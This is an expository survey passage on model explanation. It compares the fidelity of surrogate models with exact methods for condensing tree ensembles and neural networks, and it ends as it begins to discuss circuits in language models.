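Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2024) show in *Explaining neural networks without access to training data* that a surrogate model can mislead an outside auditor about nearly everyone. They used the records of 30,000 credit-card clients in Taiwan and a neural network that predicts which clients will default. Such records are confidential, so an auditor might have to query the network with invented clients. The researchers did this with 10,000 invented clients and fitted a decision tree to the network's answers. The tree first tested whether one past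 payment exceeded 373,000. If it did, the tree predicted "no default", however often the client had missed payments.

Only six of the 30,000 real clients had made a payment that large. None of the six defaulted, so the rule was right for the few people it covered. The tree did much worse on everyone else, because it put nearly all of them in a single leaf labelled "default". It agreed with the network on only 25.3% of the real clients, but an auditor without their records would have seen only the 82.7% agreement on the invented ones.

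This tree was unusually bad. Over ten repetitions, the same method of inventing clients produced trees with an average fidelity of 69.2% on real clients and a standard deviation of 17.6 percentage points. But an auditor without real records can't tell whether a given tree is good or bad.

Marton and colleagues propose a different method, the I-Net, a second neural network trained to turn the first one's parameters into a tree. Its tree predicts default mainly when a client's recent payment is at least three months late, which is much more sensible. However, its fidelity was 75.8%, only about one percentage point better than always predicting "no default". If a tree that predicts "default" for almost everybody matches the network 25.3% of the time, one that always predicts "no default" would match it about 74.7%.

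### Features left out and features brought in

Both models reject an applicant with an income of 0.45 and a history of 0.1. The lender's total for this applicant is 0.27 + 0.04 = 0.31, which is 0.19 below the total for an applicant who is average on both features (0.50). History accounts for 0.16 of that gap, or 84%, and income for 0.03, but the surrogate's explanation lists income as the only reason.

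If the lender has to state the principal reason for a rejection, this surrogate leads it to state the wrong one. The applicant also has no reason to check their credit history, so they might never find out if the low figure came from a mix-up with somebody else's records.

Auditors can go wrong if they treat a feature's absence from the tree as more than weak evidence that the reference model ignores it. A tree of depth three has at most seven tests, so if the reference model uses 30 features, at least 23 of them can't appear in the tree, however important they are.

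A surrogate can also use a feature that the reference model doesn't. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of models that predict reoffending, most of which use age and criminal history but not race. Both features correlate with race in the data, so a fairly accurate surrogate could include a rule that predicts an arrest because the person is black. That rule would match many of the model's predictions but misrepresent how the model computes them.

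Rudin argues that something like this happened with COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, and Rudin thinks it may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. Its formula is secret, so Rudin can't show that it ignores race, only that a linear surrogate couldn't settle the question. A model that ignores race can still treat racial groups very differently through features that correlate with it. To correct that, somebody would need to know which features are responsible, and anyone relying on this surrogate would look for a race input that may not exist.

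Someone can also choose a surrogate because it hides a feature's influence. *When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) distinguishes such intentional deception from unintentional deception.

### Thresholds that the reference model doesn't have

The lender trades income against history, so an extra 0.1 of history makes up for about 0.07 of income. Raising an applicant's income from 0.49 to 0.51 adds only 0.012 to the lender's total, but the surrogate's rule makes it look as if the lender has a minimum income. A loan officer who learned the policy from the surrogate would turn away people with modest incomes and excellent histories.

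A larger tree has smaller errors but more thresholds. The tree with four bands of history, which disagrees with the lender on only 4.2% of the square, requires an income above 0.75 from applicants with a history below 0.25, and above 0.58 from those with a history between 0.25 and 0.5. An applicant with a history of 0.24 might work hard to reach 0.26, expecting to lower the income they need by 0.17, when the lender's rule would lower it by only 0.013.

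### Advice that does not work

The applicant with an income of 0.45 and a history of 0.1 wants to know how to get approved. The surrogate's answer is to raise their income just above 0.5. Suppose they do this and apply again. Their total is now about 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34, so the lender rejects them again. To find the income they really need, we set the lender's total equal to its threshold:

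$$0.6 \times \text{income} + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.5, \qquad \text{income} = \frac{0.46}{0.6} \approx 0.77$$

They needed an increase of 0.32, more than six times what they were told. It would have been easier to make the smallest combined change that reaches the lender's boundary, to an income of about 0.67 and a history of about 0.25, but nobody would find that option from the surrogate tree because it doesn't use history. After the second rejection, the surrogate is no help because this person should have been approved under its rule.

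The four-band tree does better, but its advice fails too:

| Source of the advice | Income to exceed | Lender's total at that income | Lender's decision just above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate with one split | 0.50 | 0.34 | Reject |
| Tree with four bands | 0.75 | 0.49 | Reject |
| Lender's own rule | 0.77 | 0.50 | Approve |

Across the whole square, the four-band tree's advice fails for 52% of the applicants whom both models reject, not much better than the one-split surrogate's 60%. The tree's income cut-off in each band is right for someone in the middle of the band, so it is too low for everyone in the band with a weaker history. The shortfalls are much smaller, though, at most 0.08 in income compared with 0.33 for the one-split surrogate.

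When the advice works, it usually calls for a larger change than necessary. An applicant with an income of 0.3 and a history of 0.7 needs an income of 0.37, but the surrogate's advice is to raise it above 0.5. That is almost three times the necessary increase, and the applicant might give up instead. An applicant who succeeded wouldn't discover the mistake, because the lender would approve them as promised.

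The lender could prevent all these failures by running the suggested change through its own model before giving any advice.

### Attributions computed on a surrogate

Researchers also use surrogates to get feature attributions for models that are hard to analyse directly. These surrogates can be far too large to read, because they are used to compute SHAP values. Two studies from 2026, one in medicine and one in driving, reported how well their surrogates fitted.

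In *A Robustness-Oriented Quantum–Classical Hybrid Machine Learning Pipeline for Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, Zorlu and Colak (2026) tested a simulated quantum classifier that labels breast tumours as malignant or benign from eight measurements of cell nuclei. To explain it, they fitted a surrogate, a gradient-boosted tree ensemble, to its labels and computed SHAP values on the surrogate. On 171 test cases, the surrogate matched all but about five of the classifier's labels, a fidelity of 97.1%. It ranked the cases in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.82, but its probabilities matched the classifier's poorly, with an $R^2$ of 0.27.

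Much of that misfit probably comes from scale, since the ordinary correlation between the two sets of probabilities was 0.91. A surrogate fitted only to labels has little information about the scale. But SHAP divides up a model's score, so a score on the wrong scale gives attributions of the wrong size.

The surrogate had the same top five features as CatBoost, a tree ensemble that Zorlu and Colak trained on the true diagnoses. The size of the largest nuclei ranked first in the surrogate, while the most severe indentations in the nuclei's outlines ranked first in CatBoost. Zorlu and Colak find the overlap encouraging. With eight features, it would happen by chance only once in 56 times, but the two sets of attributions might well have agreed however the quantum classifier worked, because both came from boosted trees fitted to the same cells with largely the same labels.

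Zorlu and Colak didn't compute attributions on the quantum classifier itself, so their study doesn't measure explanation fidelity. Eight features have only 256 subsets, so estimating the attributions directly looks feasible, at least on a simulator. They concede that a surrogate can mask a model's local quirks and that the agreement is "global rather than pointwise", but a doctor explaining one patient's result needs agreement for that patient.

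In *Explainable AI analysis of brake control in CARLA*, Wang, Ke and colleagues (2026) studied a hand-written braking rule for a simulated car, whose known formula made it a useful reference model. The rule combines four risks: a short distance to the vehicle ahead, a short time to collision, a high closing speed and dense traffic. They fitted tree ensembles as surrogates for the rule's braking commands in two simulated towns, with an $R^2$ of 0.975 and 0.992. SHAP ranked distance, time to collision and closing speed highest in both towns. This is good evidence that an accurate surrogate can recover the main factors in a model.

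Wang and colleagues also trained a second controller to copy the rule from records of its driving in one town. On new data from that town, the copy reached an $R^2$ of 0.978. They then compared SHAP rankings for the rule and the copy, again using a surrogate for each. The correlation was 0.85 in the training town but only 0.28 in the other. In the second town, the previous braking command had become much more important, although it isn't part of the rule's risk formula. Braking usually continues from one moment to the next, so a copy can predict the next command quite well from the previous one. An engineer who studied the copy to learn about the rule could wrongly conclude that the rule uses its own previous command.

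Neither correlation is easy to interpret. The copy had a safety fallback that used the original formula in risky situations. The fallback was active in 79% of the records from the first town and less than 0.1% of those from the second, so some of the agreement in the first town came from the formula itself. The low correlation for the second town may exaggerate the difference, since three of the top five features still matched. Wang and colleagues concede that even a very good fit does not turn attributions into "exact mechanistic proofs" of how a controller works.

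### Whether an unfaithful explanation must be wrong

Rudin thinks errors like these are unavoidable. If an explanation matched the original model completely, people could use it and discard the original. If they still need the original, the explanation must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the original on 90% of cases is wrong on the other 10%. A reader who can't tell which cases those are can't trust the explanation, and so can't trust the original model either.

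The argument works well against a surrogate that must give an answer for every input. An exact copy may exist, such as a single tree compiled from an ensemble, but either people can read it and don't need the ensemble, or it is too large to help them.

The argument is weaker against explanations in general, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false. "With your history of 0.1, you need an income above 0.77" is short and true of the lender's model to the nearest hundredth. It doesn't cover other applicants, so it can't replace the model. The lender can get this kind of explanation by querying the reference model, without building a surrogate.

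The 90% figure should also be interpreted carefully. The lender can identify cases where the two models' labels differ and withhold the surrogate's explanations for them, but some of the remaining explanations may still be wrong. Rudin points out that a surrogate that performs almost identically to the original may use completely different features.

Rudin supports using a simple model from the start, citing three rules based on age and past crimes that predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. When people do use surrogates, Rudin would call the output "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) is more favourable to surrogates, treating interpretative models as an indirect path to understanding, but it also warns that calling such aids explanations risks trivialising the term.

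### The comparison with scientific models

Philosophers of science have questioned whether being wrong somewhere is such a serious fault. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, observes that science has not traditionally required strict truth, and that scientists deliberately put distortions, called idealisations, into their models. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as if they took up no space and didn't attract one another. This is false of every gas, but the law still helps students understand why a sealed container is under more pressure when it is hot.

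The same defence applies to surrogates. Leaving things out makes a surrogate simple enough to grasp. Giving a feature no weight can signal that it makes little difference, just as leaving the attraction between molecules out of the gas law signals that it is negligible. A surrogate can also isolate the pattern a reader cares about, such as the effect of small changes to an application, from everything else in a large network. On this view, a surrogate can provide real understanding even if it computes its answers differently from the reference model and sometimes gets them wrong.

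This is a good reply to the claim that unfaithful models can never help anyone understand anything, but it doesn't show that a particular surrogate does help. Physicists know what the gas law leaves out and roughly when that starts to matter, for instance at high pressure. The loan surrogate gives history no weight, although history makes a large difference to many applicants, and they can't learn this from the surrogate.

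The comparison also fails because scientists often use idealised models when they have no direct way to find out what they want to know. A lender can submit any application to its model and see the result, so it has much less excuse for giving an applicant an approximate answer.

In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez defends very simple surrogates but doesn't think they are idealisations in either of the usual senses. Some idealisations are simplifications that scientists hope to remove as their methods improve, but removing every simplification from a surrogate would return us to the model we couldn't understand. Other idealisations keep only the factors that make the difference. We can't say that a surrogate does this, because many equally accurate surrogates exist and they use different features. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues similarly,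 in statistical terms, that incompatible explanations will do equally well unless the questions put to a system can distinguish between them.

Páez instead judges a surrogate by what people can do with it. They understand a model if they can use it successfully and correctly work out what would happen if the inputs were different. The surrogate must approximate the reference model reasonably well, and user studies must show that people can interpret it. Researchers often neglect such studies. In a survey Páez cites, only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations included one.

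According to Páez, the people subject to a model's decisions benefit most from a simple surrogate. The failed loan advice is a hard case for this claim. The applicant fully understood the surrogate's rule, "income above 0.5", but got the wrong answer when they used it to work out what would happen if their income rose. By Páez's own standard, they didn't understand the lender's model. A user study that only tested whether people could read the surrogate would have missed this, because their answers would have been correct for the surrogate.

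Páez's main example is a small tree that imitates a reference model of diabetes risk, from which patients can see that lower cholesterol and less tobacco would improve their classification. A patient needs to know whether these changes would alter the reference model's label, which the tree may get wrong, and whether they would improve the patient's health. Páez acknowledges that the tree doesn't supply this causal information. The evidence that giving up smoking improves health comes from medicine.

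Sullivan takes a position between Rudin and the defenders of surrogates, arguing that some distortions are successful idealisations and others are deceptive, so each needs to be evaluated. Sullivan concludes that leading feature-importance and counterfactual methods are subject to "idealization failure", but also suggests remedies.

### Uses that tolerate simplification

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines an explanation as a simpler model built to answer a chosen set of questions about a system, and measures its fidelity by its errors on those questions. This helps settle the dispute, because a surrogate can be good enough for one set of questions but useless for another.

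The loan surrogate gives a fair overview. A new manager could correctly learn from it that higher incomes help and that income is the most important factor in the lender's model. If applicants are spread evenly over the square, the manager could also learn the approval rate. The surrogate gets one decision in six wrong, but it wrongly approves as many people as it wrongly rejects, so both models approve exactly half. Errors don't always cancel like this, especially within subgroups. But the manager would be wrong to conclude from the surrogate that history doesn't matter. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) accepts approximate accounts of how inputs relate to outputs as explanations in a weak sense, but always requires someone to assess their fidelity.

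Developers looking for faults can tolerate even more error, because they can test what the surrogate suggests on the reference model. In a well-known demonstration, LIME revealed that an image classifier was using snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies. A developer who sees this can check it by giving the classifier pictures of huskies in snow. If the surrogate was wrong, the developer has lost only a little time.

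Someone asking about their own case can't rely on errors cancelling out, and usually can't run tests. A rejected applicant needs to know why they were rejected and what change would reverse the decision. A surrogate that is right about most other people doesn't help if it is wrong about this applicant. The same applies to a patient, or to a defendant whose risk score a judge is about to consider. A surrogate may still suggest where to look, but whoever gives the explanation should check it against the reference model first.

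Whether a surrogate is good enough for an audit depends on what the auditor needs to establish. An auditor estimating overall approval rates may be able to use a surrogate whose errors are small and well measured. But a surrogate fitted to labels on past records isn't enough to certify that a lender doesn't use a certain feature, because the surrogate may match every label by using a different feature, as with the two income fields.

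## Condensing tree ensembles and small networks from their internals

An auditor who can't use a surrogate to certify that a random forest ignores a certain feature may be able to certify this from the forest itself. A forest's label can change only at a threshold that one of its trees tests. An auditor with white-box access can read all of those thresholds, but one limited to queries has to search for the places where the label changes and may miss some. White-box condensing, which builds a simpler model from the reference model's own parts, can therefore account for every possible input without sampling.

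Suppose a lender's forest has three trees with one split each and decides by majority vote. Its two features, *x* and *y*, run from 0 to 1. The first tree votes to approve if *x* > 0.3, the second if *x* > 0.6 and the third if *y* > 0.5.

The three thresholds divide the unit square into six rectangles. No tree's vote changes inside a rectangle, so one query in each would reveal the forest's label for every possible applicant. If the thresholds were unknown, a million queries would locate the rectangles' edges only approximately.

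We can also work out the labels by merging the trees into a single tree that gives exactly the same labels. It approves if *x* > 0.6, because the first two trees both approve and outvote the third. It rejects if *x* ≤ 0.3, because the first two both reject. In between, the first two disagree, so the third decides, approving if *y* > 0.5.

A surrogate with the single split *x* > 0.45 rejects applicants with *x* between 0.3 and 0.45 whom the forest approves for their high *y*, and approves applicants with *x* between 0.45 and 0.6 whom the forest rejects for their low *y*. Each group fills an area of 0.15 × 0.5, so the surrogate disagrees with the forest on 15% of the square, the lowest disagreement possible with a single split.

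The exact tree also loses the vote counts. The forest approves an applicant at (0.9, 0.9) by three votes to none and one at (0.9, 0.2) by two to one, but the tree sends both to the same endpoint. If the lender refers every split vote to a loan officer, applicants in 65% of the square go to the officer, and the lender can't identify them from the exact tree. A tree that keeps the vote counts needs six endpoints instead of four. With white-box access, a builder can copy the labels, the votes or the whole computation exactly, but has to choose which to preserve. Some methods that use a model's internals preserve none of them exactly.

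### Compiling a forest into one diagram

Gossen and Steffen's method turns a forest into an algebraic decision diagram. A decision diagram is like a decision tree whose branches can rejoin, so that paths with the same remaining tests share them. In an algebraic diagram the endpoints can hold numbers, which makes it possible to add two diagrams together. For the three-tree forest, the method works like this:

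1. Write each tree as a small diagram that ends in 1 for a vote to approve and 0 for a vote to reject.
2. Fix an order for the tests, here *x* > 0.3, then *x* > 0.6, then *y* > 0.5. Every path must follow this order.
3. Add the first two diagrams. The total is 0 if *x* is at most 0.3, 2 if it is above 0.6, and 1 in between. No applicant can have an *x* that is both below 0.3 and above 0.6, so drop that path.
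4. Add the third diagram. The endpoints now hold totals from 0 to 3, and there are five tests: two on *x*, and one on *y* for each of the three ranges of *x*.
5. Replace totals of 0 and 1 with "reject", and 2 and 3 with "approve". In the outer two ranges of *x*, the test on *y* now leads to the same label either way, so delete it. Three tests remain.

With more than two classes, each endpoint holds a list of votes. The labels stay exact throughout, but the fifth step discards the vote counts. A builder who needs the counts can stop after the fourth step and accept a larger diagram.

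*Large Random Forests* (2019) presents this kind of merging mainly as a way to speed up classification. It describes combining thousands of trees into a compact diagram that classifies inputs several orders of magnitude faster.

A condensed forest can also be small enough to read. In *Compilation-Based Explainability of Tree Ensembles*, Murtovi (2025) gives the example of four trees that identify species of iris using a total of 11 tests. The equivalent diagram has two tests. It classifies a flower as setosa if its petals are shorter than 2.5. It classifies the remaining flowers as versicolor if their petals are narrower than 1.75, and as virginica otherwise.

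One of the four trees also tests sepal length, which doesn't appear in the diagram. The diagram is exact, so sepal length never changes the forest's label, though it can still change the number of votes.

### Building an exact tree

Murtovi, Schlüter and Steffen, in *An Efficient Compilation-Based Approach to Explaining Random Forests Through Decision Trees*, build a tree instead of a diagram. They start with the forest's first tree, replace each of its endpoints with a copy of the second tree, and continue until they have added every tree. If a forest has *n* trees with *m* endpoints each, the result has $m^n$ endpoints, so 25 trees with ten endpoints each would produce $10^{25}$.

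As it builds, their program avoids most of this growth by skipping any test whose answer follows from earlier ones and by ending a path once the remaining trees can't change the majority. In the three-tree forest, an applicant who fails *x* > 0.3 must also fail *x* > 0.6. That makes two votes to reject, so the path ends there. The program also stores identical subtrees only once.

It can sometimes stop even earlier by looking ahead. Suppose a forest has five trees, and three of them vote the same way whenever some measurement is at least 5. Once a path has established that the measurement is at least 5, those three votes are certain, so the program can end the path with the exact label, whatever the other two trees do. Murtovi and colleagues had earlier tried a faster rule that could stop before half the trees had voted, but it didn't guarantee the forest's label.

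They compared the new method with Gossen and Steffen's on forests for 19 datasets. The forests had 15 to 100 trees, none more than four levels deep. The table gives the results of Gossen and Steffen's method, with early stopping added, for six of them.

| Dataset | Features | Trees | Nodes in the forest | Nodes in the diagram | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| threeOf9 | 9 | 100 | 1,364 | 3 | 0.12 seconds |
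| iris | 4 | 100 | 1,200 | 1,802 | 2.6 seconds |
| banknote | 4 | 100 | 1,998 | 57,066 | 64 seconds |
| ring | 20 | 25 | 625 | 190,706 | 151 seconds |
| ecoli | 7 | 100 | 2,532 | 1,109,022 | 55 minutes |
| segmentation | 19 | 15 | 329 | 9,216,490 | 27 minutes |

The number of trees poorly predicts the size of the diagram. The 100 trees for threeOf9 use only nine distinct tests, which can be combined in few ways, while the 15 trees for segmentation use 148 distinct tests on 19 features.

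Murtovi and colleagues found their fastest version 13.6 times as fast on average, and it cut the time for the ecoli dataset from 55 minutes to 20 seconds. Its trees were about three times as large as the diagrams. On the ring dataset, however, it took 57 minutes and produced a tree with 107 million nodes, 561 times as many as the diagram. They attribute the diagrams' compactness to the fixed order of tests, which lets more paths share their remaining tests. Trying the diagram as well as the tree therefore makes sense when there is time. All of these forests were quite shallow, and several hundred deep trees would be much harder to compile by either method.

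### Finding the smallest exact tree

The exact tree for the lender's three-tree forest is deeper than it needs to be. It applies three tests to some applicants, but two are enough if the first is on *y*. Applicants with *y* above 0.5 need an *x* above 0.3, and everyone else needs an *x* above 0.6.

Vidal and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, search for the smallest tree that behaves exactly like an ensemble. They use dynamic programming, solving small blocks of neighbouring rectangles first and reusing the answers for larger blocks. A block with only one label needs no tests. For any other block, the algorithm tries each possible split, adds one to the depth of the deeper side, and keeps the smallest result.

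In the example, the top half of the square changes label only at *x* = 0.3 and the bottom half only at *x* = 0.6. Each half needs one test, so a tree that splits on *y* first has a depth of two. A tree that splits on *x* first has a depth of three, because one side always needs two more tests.

The six rectangles form only 18 possible blocks, but ten features with nine thresholds each would form about 2.5 × 10¹⁷. The algorithm uses rules to skip many of them, and it finds the optimal tree for many datasets of practical interest. But the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. According to *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023), the running time eventually grows exponentially with the number of features, and the smallest exact tree can be as deep as all the original trees put together. An exact tree for ten trees of depth three could therefore need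 30 questions for a single decision.

For larger problems, Vidal and Schiffer offer a faster method whose tree is still exact but not necessarily the smallest. They also tried pruning the finished trees on six datasets, because many branches contributed little to classifying the data. Pruning made the trees much simpler and did not seem to harm their predictions, but a pruned tree is no longer guaranteed to match the ensemble everywhere.

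The two exact trees also give different explanations for some decisions. For an applicant at (0.8, 0.2), the path in the first tree is "*x* is above 0.6", while the path in the shallower tree is "*y* is at most 0.5 and *x* is above 0.6". The applicant's low *y* lost them a vote, but the second path might lead them to conclude that it helped.

Another exact approach keeps the ensemble's form but uses fewer trees. Vidal and Ferry's method removes some trees and reweights the votes of the rest so that every input keeps its original label. Because there are infinitely many possible inputs, the program proposes a smaller ensemble and searches for an input to which the old and new ensembles give different labels. If it finds one, it adds that input to its constraints and proposes another ensemble. It repeats this until the search proves that no such input exists, which means the smaller ensemble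 is exact.

The builder can't remove any of the lender's three trees without changing some decisions. If the builder drops the second tree and gives the first the larger weight, the search could return (0.5, 0.2), which the new ensemble approves and the old one rejects. If the third tree gets the larger weight instead, the two ensembles give different decisions for (0.1, 0.9).

### Selecting a few of the ensemble's rules

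A forest is also a large collection of rules, one for each path through its trees. Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, choose a handful of them using integer programming, a way of optimising yes-or-no choices under constraints. Their program solves

$$\max_z\ \lambda \sum_j \phi_j z_j - (1-\lambda)\sum_j \xi_j z_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j A_{ij} z_j = 1 \ \text{for every } i, \quad \sum_j z_j \le \ell$$

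The variable $z_j$ is 1 if the program keeps rule *j* and 0 if not. $\phi_j$ measures how many of the rule's tests recur in other rules of the forest, and $\xi_j$ is the rule's error on the training data. $A_{ij}$ is 1 if training record *i* satisfies rule *j*. Every training record must satisfy exactly one of the chosen rules, and the program can keep at most $\ell$ rules. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two aims, and Bonasera and Carrizosa set it to 0.5.

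If a new input satisfies several of the chosen rules, the method applies the one that covers the most training records. If it satisfies none, the method predicts the most common class.

The method uses the forest's own parts but isn't exact. It measures each rule's error against the true outcomes, and its formula doesn't include the forest's majority vote. The method is also limited to rules that the trees already contain. The three-tree forest has only six, such as "*x* is above 0.3" and "*y* is at most 0.5". If the training records are spread over the whole square, the method can put each one under exactly one rule only by taking both rules from the same tree. The result disagrees with the forest on at least 15% of the square, no better than the one-split surrogate. To do better, the method would need a rule such as "*x* is above 0.3 and *y* is above 0.5", which none of the trees contains.

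Bonasera and Carrizosa tested the method on 14 classification datasets, using forests of 500 trees with two levels each and allowing at most four rules. The rules disagreed with the forest on 10.7% of cases on average, and a typical run took about a minute. SIRUS, which takes its rules from a forest it grows itself, disagreed on only 5.4%. But 35.5% of the original forest's trees shared at least one test with Bonasera and Carrizosa's rules, compared with 6.4% for SIRUS. Sharing tests with more of the forest's trees therefore didn't lead to better agreement with its decisions.

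In tests on 22 regression datasets, where forests predict numbers, the method kept about eight rules from 500 trees and typically took seven minutes. For forests that classify time series, such as daily electricity demand, it kept about six rules, which were 74% accurate on average, compared with 84% for the full forests.

### Merging neurons into an abstract network

Neural networks are harder to condense exactly. Methods usually start with the ReLU neuron, which outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise passes the input through unchanged. If a neuron is off for every allowed input, we can delete it. If it is always on, it only does linear arithmetic, which the next layer can absorb. Vidal and Ferry cite work that uses integer programming to find both kinds of neuron and remove them without changing any prediction. This method can't shrink a network whose neurons are all on for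 some inputs and off for others.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, give up exact outputs but keep a guarantee about explanations. Their "sufficient explanations" are sufficient reasons that must fix the label only while the other features stay within a chosen distance of their original values. Proving that a set of features is sufficient requires checking infinitely many inputs, which is very slow for a large network, so they check a smaller, abstract network instead.

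Merging neurons that behave alike, while tracking the greatest error this could cause, produces a smaller, abstract network. For each class, this network outputs a range that always contains the original network's score. If the lowest possible score for the predicted class is at least as high as the highest possible score for any other class, the original network must predict the same class. A sufficient explanation for the abstract network is therefore also sufficient for the original.

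The reverse isn't true, because the ranges may be too wide. Bassan and colleagues deal with this by refining the network:

1. Start with every feature in the explanation, and try letting one of them vary.
2. Check the abstract network. If its ranges still guarantee the label, leave the feature out.
3. If they don't, find an input for which the guarantee fails and run it through the original network. If the original label changes, the feature must stay in.
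4. If the original label doesn't change, split some of the merged neurons apart and check again.

They illustrate this with a tiny network that has three inputs and gives class 1 a score of 15 and class 2 a score of 46. When only the third input is fixed, the abstract network's score ranges are 4 to 28 for class 1 and 17 to 59 for class 2. These overlap, so the check is inconclusive. Splitting one neuron back out narrows the ranges to 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which proves that the third input alone is sufficient for the class 2 prediction.

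The procedure ends with an explanation from which no feature can be removed, the same one the slower method would find using the full network. It took 41% less time on handwritten digits, 36% less on small photographs and 56% less on traffic signs. With a limit of 100 seconds per digit, the explanations averaged 204 pixels, compared with 409 for the slower method. Anchors and SIS, which rely on sampling, produced sufficient explanations for at most 25% of images in any of the three collections, compared with 100% for Bassan and colleagues' method.

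Anchors needed only about half a second per digit, though, while the proven explanations took two minutes for digits and nearly three hours for traffic signs. Bassan and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on verification software that can't yet handle the most advanced networks. The guarantee also covers only inputs close to the original. People are meant to read only the finished explanation, not the abstract network, because the program builds a new network for each check. At 204 pixels, the explanation covers about a quarter of the image.

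### Regimes from activation patterns

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. As long as the same neurons stay on, its output is a linear function of its input, with weights we can calculate exactly. For example, a network that computes max(0, *x* − 0.3) + max(0, *y* − 0.5) outputs *x* + *y* − 0.8 where both neurons are on and *x* − 0.3 where only the first is on. Each pattern of on and off neurons defines a cell of the input space with its own formula.

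This describes the network exactly, but a deep network may have so many cells that almost every input gets its own. *REALM* (Cheng, Na and Li, 2026) groups the cells into a manageable number of regimes. It first trains a student network with a single hidden layer of 256 or 512 neurons to imitate the original, because a shallower network has fewer cells. It then records which of the student's neurons are on for each training input, clusters similar patterns into regimes and fits a linear model in each. A separate logistic regression, called the explanatory gate, describes which features put an input in a particular regime.

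None of these steps is exact. The regimes are defined by the cells of the student, which only imitates the original network. Clustering merges cells with different formulas. REALM fits the linear models mainly to the true outcomes, although where a regime has too few real inputs, it adds artificial ones labelled by the original network. Cheng and colleagues measured accuracy but didn't report how often REALM agrees with the original network. Their results therefore support REALM as a fairly readable model in its own right, but not yet as an explanation of the original network.

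In predicting hourly bicycle rentals, the original network's typical error was 89 bikes and the student's was 90. REALM's error was 142, compared with 203 for a single linear model, so most of the lost accuracy came from replacing the student with 50 linear models. For predicting forest cover types, the AUC (a measure of how well a model separates classes, where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.995 to 0.963 with 30 regimes. On handwritten digits, ten regimes nearly matched the original network.

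More regimes can improve the fit, but they make the model harder to read. For California house prices, REALM used 150 regimes, and the linear model in the largest one used all eight features. If the others do the same, a reader has 1,200 weights to interpret. The gate was also less reliable there, with an AUC of 0.738 for predicting the regime, so its explanation of why a house belongs to a regime is often wrong. The same feature can have opposite effects in different regimes. In the forest data, one soil type had a weight of −7.77 in one regime and +7.76 in another, so a reader who gets the regime wrong may also get the direction of the effect wrong.

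### When the exact model is too large to read

The most serious objection to exact condensing methods is that they often produce models no person can read. Fifteen small trees for the segmentation data, for example, became a diagram with nine million nodes.

The simplest remedy is to remove impossible paths, such as those on which *x* is both below 0.3 and above 0.6, which doesn't change any label. But Murtovi and colleagues' program already does this, and the tree still had 107 million nodes afterwards. The program can't remove combinations that are impossible only in real life, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience, because the thresholds don't rule them out.

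A builder can go further and require agreement only on plausible inputs. Vidal and Ferry describe two methods from 2026 that do this when removing trees from an ensemble, and both allow smaller ensembles. One scores how plausible each input is and sets the cut-off so that the guarantee covers a chosen share of the data. The other also leaves out inputs on which the original ensemble isn't confident.

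The surrogate's errors affect people outside the guaranteed region, who may have unusual records or be close to the decision boundary. In the three-tree forest, suppose we count only unanimous votes as confident. The forest is unanimous on 35% of the square, and the surrogate with the single split *x* > 0.45 is always right there. It would pass the restricted test and still give the wrong label to 15% of the whole square. A guarantee limited to confident cases is therefore little use to an applicant who wants to know what would change the decision.

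Showing less of the model at a time may also help. Forest GUMP, a web tool for people without a background in machine learning, can reduce the diagram to one that separates a single class from all the others. *Language-Driven Engineering An Interdisciplinary Software Development Paradigm* (2024) explains that the tool can also highlight the path for a single input. Both views are exact, but the first omits the distinctions between the other classes and the second covers only one input.

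The path for one case can still be long and include irrelevant conditions. In the first exact tree for the lender's forest, the path for an applicant at (0.5, 0.7) is "*x* is above 0.3, *x* is at most 0.6, and *y* is above 0.5". The applicant might think raising *x* above 0.6 would hurt them. An inflated explanation avoids this by widening each feature's range as far as possible without changing the label. Here that gives "*x* is above 0.3 and *y* is above 0.5". An inflated explanation has at most one range per feature, however many nodes the compiled model has.

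Software can compute such explanations from a diagram that nobody could read. Murtovi found this several orders of magnitude faster than running a logic solver on the ensemble for each case. The diagram has to be built first, so the approach is better suited to a lender explaining thousands of decisions than to an auditor checking three. It also gives no overview, so a reader could see a correct explanation for every applicant and still not notice that the forest treats some small group strangely.

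*RuleExplorer* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) addresses that problem by keeping all of an ensemble's rules and arranging them in a hierarchy that people can browse. The top level contains common rules and some unusual ones, and users can open any group to see more. The researchers developed the tool with eight experts from banks and trading companies, who wanted to see rare rules because these can reveal faults. One such rule approves a credit card because the applicant has a driving licence, although the people it was learned from also had good incomes and credit histories.

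The exact version of a born-again tree gives every input the ensemble's label, so Li and colleagues are wrong to include it among the methods that lose fidelity by discarding rules. But a strange rule in one of the ensemble's trees can still disappear from the exact version if the other trees always outvote it. The bank might want to know about such a rule, because retraining the forest could give it the deciding vote. An expert can find it by browsing the full set of rules, but this takes time and requires working out how the votes combine.

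## Condensing one behaviour of a language model into a smaller circuit

Exact compilation can be unmanageable even for a small forest, so it is hopeless for a large language model. Even GPT-2 small, which researchers study because it is small, has about 124 million parameters. Its vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows about $10^{47}$ different ten-token prompts. A language model also has no fixed list of thresholds like a forest's, because it processes its input through smooth functions.

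A language model's individual weights are hard to interpret. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability papers, discusses interference weights as a suspected obstacle. Many features share the same limited space inside the model, so a large weight can connect two features that never interact on real text.

Researchers usually try to explain one behaviour at a time. They look for a circuit that is small enough to study but still produces the behaviour by itself.

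### Replacing everything outside the circuit

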